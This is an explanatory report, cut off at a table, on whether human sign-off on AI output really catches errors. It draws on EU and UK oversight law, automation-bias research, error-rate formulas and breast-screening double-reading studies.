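# When human sign-off on AI output catches errors and when it is a rubber stamp

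## What a sign-off is for and what the law asks of the person who gives it

Human sign-off on AI output means that a person must approve an AI system's work before it takes effect. Hospitals, banks, public agencies and software companies use it, and several laws now require some version of it. For example, a patient might ask her doctor whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and an AI system might draft a reply saying she can take the usual dose. The doctor, who has a full inbox, must approve the draft before it is sent. But the patient also takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding. If the doctor does not notice, the wrong advice goes out under his name.

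The doctor's click is a sign-off, which is a person's approval that a piece of work needs before it takes effect. The reviewer is the person who gives or refuses the sign-off, so a developer who decides whether to accept a pull request (a proposed change to a code base) is also a reviewer. Two rates describe how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects or wrongly changes. Both are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject every sound output. A rubber stamp is a sign-off whose outcome does not depend on whether the output is right, so the two rates are equal.

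### Three jobs for one signature

An organisation may want a sign-off to do more than catch errors. A signature also establishes who is responsible for the work. Once the doctor has sent the reply, the patient and the clinic both know whose advice it was. In many professions, people also learn from having their work checked. One example is the countersignature, where a senior or specialist approves someone else's work. When a senior doctor corrects a trainee's report before approving it, the trainee sees what was wrong and may write a better report next time.

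A sign-off can easily do one of these jobs without doing the others. A doctor who signs a draft without reading it is just as responsible for it as one who read it. Feedback that arrives a week late can still teach a trainee, but by then the error has reached the patient. When an AI wrote the draft, corrections improve later drafts only if someone collects them and uses them to change the system.

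In the rest of this report, a sign-off counts as effective if the reviewer stops faulty work before it takes effect. A sign-off that fails to do this may still be worth having for accountability or training, but it doesn't protect the people affected by the error, such as a patient on warfarin.

### What a reviewer can lack

The doctor could miss the ibuprofen error for several unrelated reasons. He may not know that the two drugs interact. He may know but not see the medication list, because the drafting screen shows only the patient's message. He may have forty more drafts to clear before his clinic opens. He may read the fluent, confident draft first and never form his own view. Or he may have doubts and send it anyway, because the clinic counts rewritten drafts against him. These are problems of knowledge, evidence, time, independence and the authority to refuse, respectively, and fixing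 one does little to fix the others.

Independence is the least obvious of them. In an independent check, the reviewer judges the original evidence before seeing the first answer. A check is primed if the reviewer has already seen some or all of that answer. Approving an AI draft is normally a primed check, because the reviewer sees the draft first. That allows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, or its failure to flag a problem, instead of examining the evidence oneself. Shared blind spots also limit independence, however the screen is designed. If the AI system and the doctor both tend to overlook drug interactions, the doctor's review will do little to catch them.

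The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, describes real cases of most of these failures in its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence. Social media moderators have seconds to judge an item that an automated system has flagged. In Durham, England, police officers kept the final say over suspects whom an algorithm had rated for risk of reoffending, but in practice they frequently followed the rating.

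Poland's public employment services had several of these problems at once. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got, and client advisors had formal power to override it. The advisors had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in. The display made it hard for them to tell whether a category fitted the job seeker. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

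The EDPS adds that the reviewer has to want to find the error, a condition missing from the doctor's list. Its example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 and sent out debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and the understanding to stop a bad notice, but performance targets rewarded volume and many processed notices without proper review. None of these cases comes with a catch rate, so they show how a review can fail but not how often.

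### Human involvement in data protection law

The rule with the longest record in this area is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions: contractual necessity, authorisation by law and explicit consent.

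Article 22 applies only to "solely" automated decisions, so it no longer applies once a person takes a real part in the decision. This gives companies a reason to put a reviewer at the end of the process, whether or not that person ever changes anything. In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which then applied the EU regulation, said that reviewers need authority to override the system and confidence that nobody will penalise them for it, according to Data Protection Report's summary, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The ICO also said that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

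That is about as close as the regulators come to a test of what reviewers actually do, and agreement alone is a poor guide. A reviewer whose system is right 98 times in 100 should nearly always agree with it. The EDPS cites an external audit that found police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or the system may have been mostly right. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong.

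Enforcement has so far dealt with an easier case, decisions that no human reviewed. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems, with no human decision, suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently deactivated them if their ratings stayed low. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed. Because the authority found that the decisions were fully automated, the case does little to settle how good a human reviewer would have had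 to be.

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 in UK law on 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox of the law firm TLT describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime that relies on safeguards.

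For the meaning of "meaningful", organisations can turn to draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026). The involvement has to be active and "not just a token gesture". A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
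- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

All of this applies to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions, and the review must come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement. Organisations should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager then reviews the data and issues a warning. The example leaves out what the review consisted of and whether the manager would have noticed a faulty clock.

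The ICO published the guidance as a consultation draft, and *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will feed into a statutory code of practice. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions, including this work, on 30 September 2026, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

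### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. In draft guidelines, the European Commission confirmed that a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person reviews its output, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The Act requires human oversight in addition to the other duties.

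Two articles, both quoted here from the European Commission's pages, divide that duty. *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to build and deliver it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

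Of the doctor's possible failings, these articles address knowledge and authority fairly directly, and evidence in part, through the references to interpretation tools. They do not mention time for each case, unless "support" covers it, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, as quoted on Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. On independence, the duty about automation bias is to make awareness possible, and a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule under which at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum uses. The wording leaves open whether the second person may know what the first one decided.

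Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment did not change the wording of either article.

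Much everyday sign-off falls outside these rules. Approving a pull request is not usually a decision about a person. The reply about ibuprofen is probably advice and not a "significant decision", although the ICO counts access to medical interventions among the effects that can make a decision significant.

### Competence without a test

The binding texts require a competent reviewer, but none of them specifies how to check whether a given reviewer is competent. Article 14 sets no error-detection threshold, and Article 26 requires no examination. In July 2026 the European Union weakened the one training duty that already applies, on "AI literacy". Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

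Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has heard about over-trust, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Or researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether they detect the bad outputs, intervene when they should and override accurately. The checklist costs little, but a reviewer who approves everything could pass it. The experiment measures how well people oversee the system, but it takes expertise and money, its results may not carry over to another setting, and someone has to decide whether to repeat it after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. Some organisations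 do not even get as far as a checklist. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* that the usual proof of competent oversight is an organisational chart.

The delay may help because it gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards for the Act, and a company that follows a published standard is presumed to comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The Act also provides for Commission guidelines on both articles. The standards or the guidelines could contain a real test of reviewers.

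The EDPS has gone furthest in saying what such a test would have to measure. It defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture, and "effective" oversight as involvement that has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm. By these definitions, a review is meaningful only if decisions are better with the reviewer than without. The paper recommends external audits of reviewers and cites airport X-ray screening, where software seeds errors by inserting images of fictional threats to see whether the screener reacts. But the paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it is not binding.

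### Cover for bad systems, blame for the nearest person

Some critics think that better-drafted oversight rules would not solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the technology policy scholar Ben Green starts from the empirical claim that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies assign to them. If so, the policies do not protect the public. They also do harm, because an agency that wants to use a flawed or contested algorithm can point to the human in the process, which makes the system look legitimate without improving it. Green would require the agency to justify the algorithm and show evidence that the oversight works before using it.

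The EDPS similarly objects to treating oversight as a safety net that justifies defective algorithms. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. The providers relied on oncologists to catch these errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying puzzle in 1983. An organisation installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

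Green's argument depends on the premise that reviewers don't reliably catch errors. If reviewers in some setting catch most errors, a sign-off requirement there is a real safeguard and doesn't create false legitimacy. The premise could easily be true for welfare caseworkers and false for radiologists, or the reverse.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human with little control over what happened takes the blame for an error, which protects the technology and its makers. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. As the EDPS recounts, US crash investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, and also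 that Uber's design had not adequately ensured her oversight. But as the person in the seat, she was easy to blame. The doctor is in a similar position if the clinic chooses the drafting tool, decides what the screen shows and sets the number of messages per hour, but he gets the complaint.

One reply to both critics is that a named signatory has a motive to look. If no one is named, nobody in particular has a reason to open the medication list, so even somewhat unfair blame may lead to some care.

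This seems right but incomplete, because the motive can only affect what the reviewer controls. Fear of a complaint can make a doctor read more slowly, but it can't give him more time or a better knowledge of pharmacology. It may also discourage him from correcting errors. The EDPS observes that operators hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. Overriding a right answer is the reviewer's mistake alone, whereas accepting a wrong one is partly the system's. The employer's wishes matter too. In experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, on hiring and lending decisions, participants were no more inclined to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Fear of blame therefore gives a reviewer who signs a reason to catch errors only if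 the people who assign the blame care about those errors.

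## How many errors a second check removes

Three numbers determine how much faulty work gets past a reviewer. The error rate, e, is the share of the AI system's outputs that are faulty before anyone looks at them. The other two are the reviewer's catch rate, d, and false rejection rate, f. Of all the outputs, a share e(1−d) are faulty but approved, and a share (1−e)(1−f) are sound and approved. The error rate among approved outputs is therefore:

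e(1−d) / [e(1−d) + (1−e)(1−f)]

Suppose a clinic's AI system drafts 1,000 replies to patients and 50 of them are faulty, so e is 5%. Reviewer A catches 60% of the faulty drafts and rejects 5% of the sound ones. That leaves 20 faulty drafts among about 922 approved ones, or 2.2%. Reviewer B rejects 10% of the drafts at random without reading them. This stops 5 faulty drafts and 95 sound ones. Of the 900 that go out, 45 are faulty, which is still 5%.

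The same thing happens with any rubber stamp, because d equals f and (1−d) cancels out of the formula, leaving e. Someone who approves everything is a rubber stamp, with both rates at zero, and so is reviewer B, with both at 10%. If d is lower than f, the approved drafts contain a larger share of faults than the original pile.

Reviewer B overrides the AI in 10% of cases and reviewer A in 7.75%, so a clinic that took overrides as a sign of careful review would prefer B. A low override rate, like that of the police officers who used VioGén, is just as hard to interpret as a high one.

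Reviewer A may be better than most. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages. If a reviewer had a catch rate of 30% and the same false rejection rate as A, 3.7% of the drafts they approved would be faulty.

### When a rejection creates an error

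The formula covers only approved outputs, not what happens to the rejected ones. If someone writes a good reply to replace each rejected draft, a false rejection only wastes time. But sometimes the reviewer replaces the AI's answer with another one, and if there are only two possible answers, overriding a right answer always gives a wrong one. Reviewer A's 47.5 false rejections would then be new errors on top of the 20 that A missed. The final error rate would be 6.75%, which is worse than the AI's 5% without review.

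In a two-answer task, review reduces errors only if e·d is greater than (1−e)·f, where e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of wrong answers the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct answers the reviewer rejects. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the false rejection rate. Reviewer A's catch rate is only 12 times their false rejection rate, so their review would add errors.

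Human reviewers can add more errors than they remove. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The researchers made the AI worse in steps. While it was right 90% of the time, those who used it were right only 81% of the time. They must have overturned about one in ten of its right answers, or more if they corrected any of its errors.

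In the last block, every AI answer was wrong and the physicians were right 58% of the time. Because the task had only two possible answers, this means they caught 58% of the AI's errors. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture in that block, which makes the figure harder to interpret. The physicians' review therefore improved on the AI's answers when the AI was bad, though it had made them worse when the AI was good. Half of the physicians judged each sound alone before seeing the AI's answer. Once the AI had become unreliable, the physicians were less accurate with it than that half had been in their initial judgments.

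### The ability to spot a fault and the readiness to reject

One reviewer can catch more errors than another because they are better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones, or because they are readier to reject. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates the two causes using signal detection theory, a standard account of how people pick out a signal from background noise. The paper applies the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, though for unfairness someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

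In this theory, each draft looks more or less suspicious to the doctor, and he rejects it if his suspicion passes some threshold. Faulty drafts look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because a dangerous reply can read well and a sound one can look odd. His sensitivity is how far apart the two groups look to him, and his response bias is where he sets the threshold. If he lowers the threshold, he rejects more drafts of both kinds, and his sensitivity stays the same.

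In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. It equals z(d) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Reviewer A has a sensitivity of 1.9 and a rubber stamp has zero. The table shows what happens to the clinic's 1,000 drafts if A's threshold changes but sensitivity stays at 1.9.

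| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Faulty drafts approved | Sound drafts rejected | Faulty share of approved drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, more lenient | 33% | 1% | 33 | 10 | 3.4% |
| A | 60% | 5% | 20 | 48 | 2.2% |
| A, stricter | 85% | 20% | 7 | 190 | 0.9% |
| B, rejecting at random | 10% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 5.0% |

Telling reviewers to be more careful may only move them down the table from A to the stricter A. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, gave this kind of instruction to 31 airport security officers. Half of the X-ray images in the test contained a prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or bomb. The officers worked as they would at a checkpoint for part of the test, and for the rest they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless.

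The stricter rule raised the catch rate for familiar items from 79% to 90%, but it also raised the false rejection rate from 9% to 25%. Sensitivity did not change on the measure the researchers recommend for this task. Officers spent about 11 seconds on a harmless bag instead of 7, but eye tracking showed no significant change in how often they looked at the prohibited item. These figures exclude ten officers who hardly responded to the instruction. If one bag in twenty held a prohibited item, officers using the stricter rule would catch five or six more of these items per 1,000 bags and pull aside about 150 more harmless bags. The extra catches could justify the false alarms at an airport, where each one means another bag search, but might not in a clinic where each rejected draft means a new letter.

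A strong warning can make people better at checking a computer's output. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports on untrained volunteers who searched mammograms on which a computer had drawn red boxes around suspicious areas, sometimes in the wrong place. A mild warning that the boxes could lead people to miss a cancer had no effect. But when a box was wrong, volunteers who were given a stronger warning and told to ignore the boxes made fewer misses and fewer false alarms than volunteers who were to use them. A shift in threshold would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other, so the warned volunteers had become better at the task, perhaps because they searched the rest of the image. When only one mammogram in ten contained a mass, however, the stronger warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

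An AI recommendation can also move the threshold without anyone intending it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles in which they decided whether a theme was present among 16 words. People who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked alone, while accuracy and sensitivity stayed about the same. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not set a different threshold. If this carries over to professionals, training reviewers in the subject would not stop the AI's answer from shifting their threshold.

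The largest set of measurements is in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recognising deepfake videos. When the AI contradicted their own view, people rejected 80% of its wrong answers, but also 66% of its right ones. By the formula above, this is a sensitivity of about 0.4, far below reviewer A's 1.9. People mostly kept their first opinion rather than deferring to the AI, and that too brings a reviewer close to a rubber stamp.

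To raise sensitivity, an organisation usually has to change what the reviewer can see or recognise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation and training as reasons why overseers miss relevant cues. A medication list beside the draft would probably help the doctor more than a reminder to be careful. AI reviewers also miss things, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports five kinds of remedy, including new prompts and repeated votes, for their failure to notice omissions in AI-written clinical notes. Each remedy changed how readily the system raised an alarm, but none made its detection good enough to use on a single note.

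### Shared blind spots

Reviewers catch some kinds of fault more easily than others, although the examples so far have given each reviewer a single catch rate. At their usual threshold, the airport officers caught 79% of the prohibited items they knew from training but only 58% of the unfamiliar ones.

The direction of an error can matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The teachers could see which answers were right, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too generous,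 the supposed source of the mark made no measurable difference.

So the d in the formula has to be the catch rate on the errors the AI system makes. Suppose the clinic measured reviewer A's 60% on mistakes typical of junior doctors, such as misread test results, while the AI's mistakes are mostly fluent replies that overlook a drug interaction. If A catches only 20% of those, about 942 drafts are approved and 40 of them, or 4.2%, are faulty. The review has lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point from the original 5%, even though A is just as careful as before.

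A second check removes fewer errors when there is a shared blind spot, a kind of error that the producer tends to make and the reviewer tends to miss. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that a second check helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, a clinician working alone is wrong on 9.5% and an AI model on 7.5%. Both are wrong on 1.5% of cases. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 0.71%, the product of the two rates.

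If the clinician's errors were independent of the model's, the clinician would know the right answer in 90.5% of the cases that the model got wrong. Because their errors overlap, the figure falls to 80%. That is also roughly the largest share of the model's errors that the clinician could catch when judging its answers, assuming that seeing a wrong answer first doesn't make the clinician less accurate.

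Errors can overlap even when nobody has copied anyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than chance would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are so hard that anyone is likely to get them wrong. Similarly, tumours that radiologists find hard to diagnose on a mammogram also tend to be hard for AI. Another possible cause is training data, since a model that learned from doctors' writing may have picked up their habits of thought.

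Berger and colleagues have evidence that people and AI tend to get the same cases wrong, even when the people have not seen the AI's answer. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The second person gave the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. The tiebreakers could not have been deferring to the AI, so the cases it got wrong must have been ones that people also find difficult. The procedure still did better than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, mainly because the AI was right 77% of the time and tiebreakers often confirmed its right answers.

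A human reviewer may still have an advantage over a second AI system. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 medical cases, in which physicians' errors differed from AI models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) likewise argues that if one AI model writes a program and a model from the same family reviews it with no separate statement of what the program should do, the chance that both miss a fault approaches the chance that a single model would miss it.

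A hospital can check whether clinicians and an AI tool make the same errors by having them judge the same cases separately, but the check needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and requiring more data if the result is uncertain. At the error rates in their example, clinicians and a tool whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000.

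### When a review is worth its cost

Even a reviewer who catches many errors may cost more than the errors would. Let L be the loss from releasing a faulty output, C the cost of rejecting a sound one, and r the cost of reviewing one output. On average, review is worth its cost if:

e·d·L > (1−e)·f·C + r

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of false rejections plus the reviewer's time. C is small if someone only has to write another reply, and can be as large as L if the reviewer replaces a right answer with a harmful one. Solving for e gives the lowest error rate at which review pays:

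e > (f·C + r) / (d·L + f·C)

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades to decide when to test a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived a "testing threshold", a probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat. The formula for that threshold in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* has the same form as the formula above, with a disease in place of the faulty output and a test in place of the reviewer.

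Suppose a faulty reply costs the clinic and the patient $500 on average, a false rejection costs $10 and a review costs $2. With an error rate of 5%, reviewer A prevents $15 of loss per draft at a cost of about $2.50. Review costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 0.8%. If A catches only 20% of the AI's errors because they share a blind spot, that threshold triples to 2.5%.

As the AI improves, review prevents less loss but costs almost the same. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, reviewer A prevents only $1.50 of loss per draft and still costs about $2.50. The share of A's rejected drafts that are sound also rises, from 61% to 94%. A may catch a smaller share of the errors too, because people miss more when faults are rare and because the remaining errors may be the hardest to see. At that point the clinic may still want a signature for accountability, but the errors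 A catches no longer justify what it pays for the review.

The harm from an error can matter more than the error rate. If a faulty reply causes $50,000 of harm, review by A is worth its cost even when only one draft in 12,000 is faulty. A clinic that weighs each type of message separately, instead of averaging over all of them, could therefore drop the review of appointment reminders and keep it for any reply that mentions a blood thinner.

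With stakes that high, though, even reviewer B passes the break-even test. At a 5% error rate, B's random rejections prevent $250 of loss per draft and cost about $3. But on those figures, the clinic would do even better by discarding every draft and having doctors write the replies themselves. A rubber stamp can pass the test only when the AI's work is too dangerous to release, so the clinic also has to compare using the reviewer with not using the AI.

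## Double reading and double checks in medicine

Medicine relied on second checks long before AI, and researchers have studied two of them closely. Many breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, which lets researchers measure how much an independent second judgement adds. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a dose before a patient receives it, but studies have found that nurses rarely make the check independently, even where the rules require it.

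### How double reading works

Double reading is the examination of the same medical image by two readers. In breast screening, each reader decides whether to recall a woman for more tests or leave her until her next routine screen. Missing a cancer is like a reviewer approving a faulty draft, while a false recall, in which the woman has no cancer, is like rejecting a sound one.

Double reading is blinded if the second reader cannot see what the first one decided. In the English screening software, a blinded second reader sees the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. Blinding is optional, and many centres do not use it. Four of the five UK screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* let the second reader see the first decision.

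Programmes also differ in what they do when the readers disagree. The simplest rule is to recall the woman if either reader wants to. English centres instead use arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel makes the final decision. Some also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) recommends that arbitrators read more than 5,000 films a year, have over two years' experience in breast screening and work in the clinics that assess recalled women.

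According to the guidance, an arbitrator can reduce false recalls but cannot increase the share of cancers found. Arbitrators review only the cases that at least one reader wanted to recall, so they never see a cancer that both readers missed. They can also introduce errors by overruling a reader who was right.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off as part of a test of AI as the second reader. The study used past mammograms of about 45,600 women from two London centres, and 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases again. Between them, the two original human readers had wanted to recall 55.7% of the women diagnosed with cancer at that screen or by the end of the next screening round, and 8.7% of the others. After arbitration, those figures were 48.0% and 3.5%.

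The arbitrators therefore spared about 2,300 women a false recall but overruled about 56 correct recalls, about one for every 40 false recalls they prevented. The programme had found 26 of those 56 cancers at the time. The other 30 came to light later, and earlier treatment might have helped some of those women.

### What a second reader adds

The Dutch programme recalls a woman if either reader wants to, which makes the second reader's contribution easy to see. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 screening examinations that 13 radiologists read in blinded pairs. (The paper uses "independent" for reading that is *not* blinded, the opposite of the usage here.) The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

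The second readers raised the number of cancers found by 13% and the number of false recalls by 23%. About one in five of the first readers' recalls turned out to be cancer, compared with about one in seven of the recalls that the second readers added.

This gain is smaller than two fully independent readers would produce. If each reader catches a fraction d of cancers and their misses are unrelated, at least one of them catches a given cancer with probability 1 − (1−d)². The women in the Dutch series had 866 known cancers, including those that appeared before the next screen, and the first readers caught 71% of them. An equally good second reader whose misses were unrelated would have raised that to 92%, but the actual figure was 81%. The second readers caught 82 of the 250 cancers that the first readers had missed, or about a third.

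Some of the remaining cancers were probably too small to see on the mammogram, or not there yet. Others may have been visible but easy for any reader to overlook. Blinding the second reader does not help detect either kind.

The value of finding the extra cancers is also debatable. Among invasive tumours, 59% of those caught only by the second reader were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those caught by the first. Some low-grade tumours would never have harmed the woman, so treating them brings her no benefit. Coolen and colleagues still favour blinded double reading. They add that a first reader might work differently without a colleague to catch missed cancers, so the 616 cancers may not be what a reader would find alone.

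Double reading with arbitration can find more cancers while reducing recalls, according to an English analysis of more than 800,000 mammograms summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (2018). The second reader finds some cancers that the first missed, and arbitration removes many of the false recalls that either reader proposed.

### When the second reader can see the first decision

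*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres to examine whether blinding changes second readers' decisions. About a third of the women had a blinded second reader. When the first reader recalled a woman, blinded second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases and unblinded ones in 33.0%. Unblinded readers seem to have agreed with some recalls that they would not have made on their own.

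They showed no such tendency when the first reader saw nothing wrong. In the researchers' model, the second reader had a 2.3% chance of recalling a woman at her first screen whom the first reader had passed, whether or not the second reader was blinded. One possible reason is that readers pass about 95% of women, so a colleague's pass adds little information, while a recall is unusual and suggests that there is something to find.

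The lost disagreements matter because, at many centres, a disagreement triggers arbitration. Suppose the first reader recalls a healthy woman because of a harmless shadow. A blinded second reader might judge her images normal, and an arbitrator could then cancel the recall. If the second reader sees the recall and agrees with it, the woman goes straight to further tests. The first readers recalled 39,407 women in the unblinded group. If blinding accounts for the whole gap of 5.6 percentage points, blinded second readers would have disagreed with about 2,200 more of these recalls, and those women could have had a third opinion.

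The final results fit this explanation. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when not. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer with blinding and 20.6% without. The share of screened women found to have cancer did not clearly differ, at 0.88% with blinding and 0.86% without. Blinding therefore seems to have spared some healthy women a recall.

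However, the centres chose whether to blind, and those that did may have differed in other ways. The first readers provide a check on this, because they decide first and have no earlier decision to copy. They too recalled a smaller share of women when the second reader was blinded, 5.09% against 5.35%. That gap is more than half as large as the one between blinded and unblinded second readers. The blinding centres may have had more experienced staff or different patients, or first readers may behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision.

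To remove the effect of differences between centres, Cooper and colleagues looked separately at six centres that used both methods, where the odds of recall were again about 12% lower with blinding. But readers at those centres could switch blinding on or off themselves, so the two groups of women may still have differed.

An earlier Dutch comparison, which Cooper and colleagues also discuss, had a better design. The programme alternated between blinded and unblinded reading each month, so the same service used both methods. With blinding, the programme found 83% of cancers, counting those that appeared between screens, and without it 76%. It also recalled more women, because every disagreement led to a recall. The Dutch team later had a third radiologist go back over the disagreements, to estimate what arbitration would have done:

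| Second reader | Rule for disagreements | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalled women with cancer |
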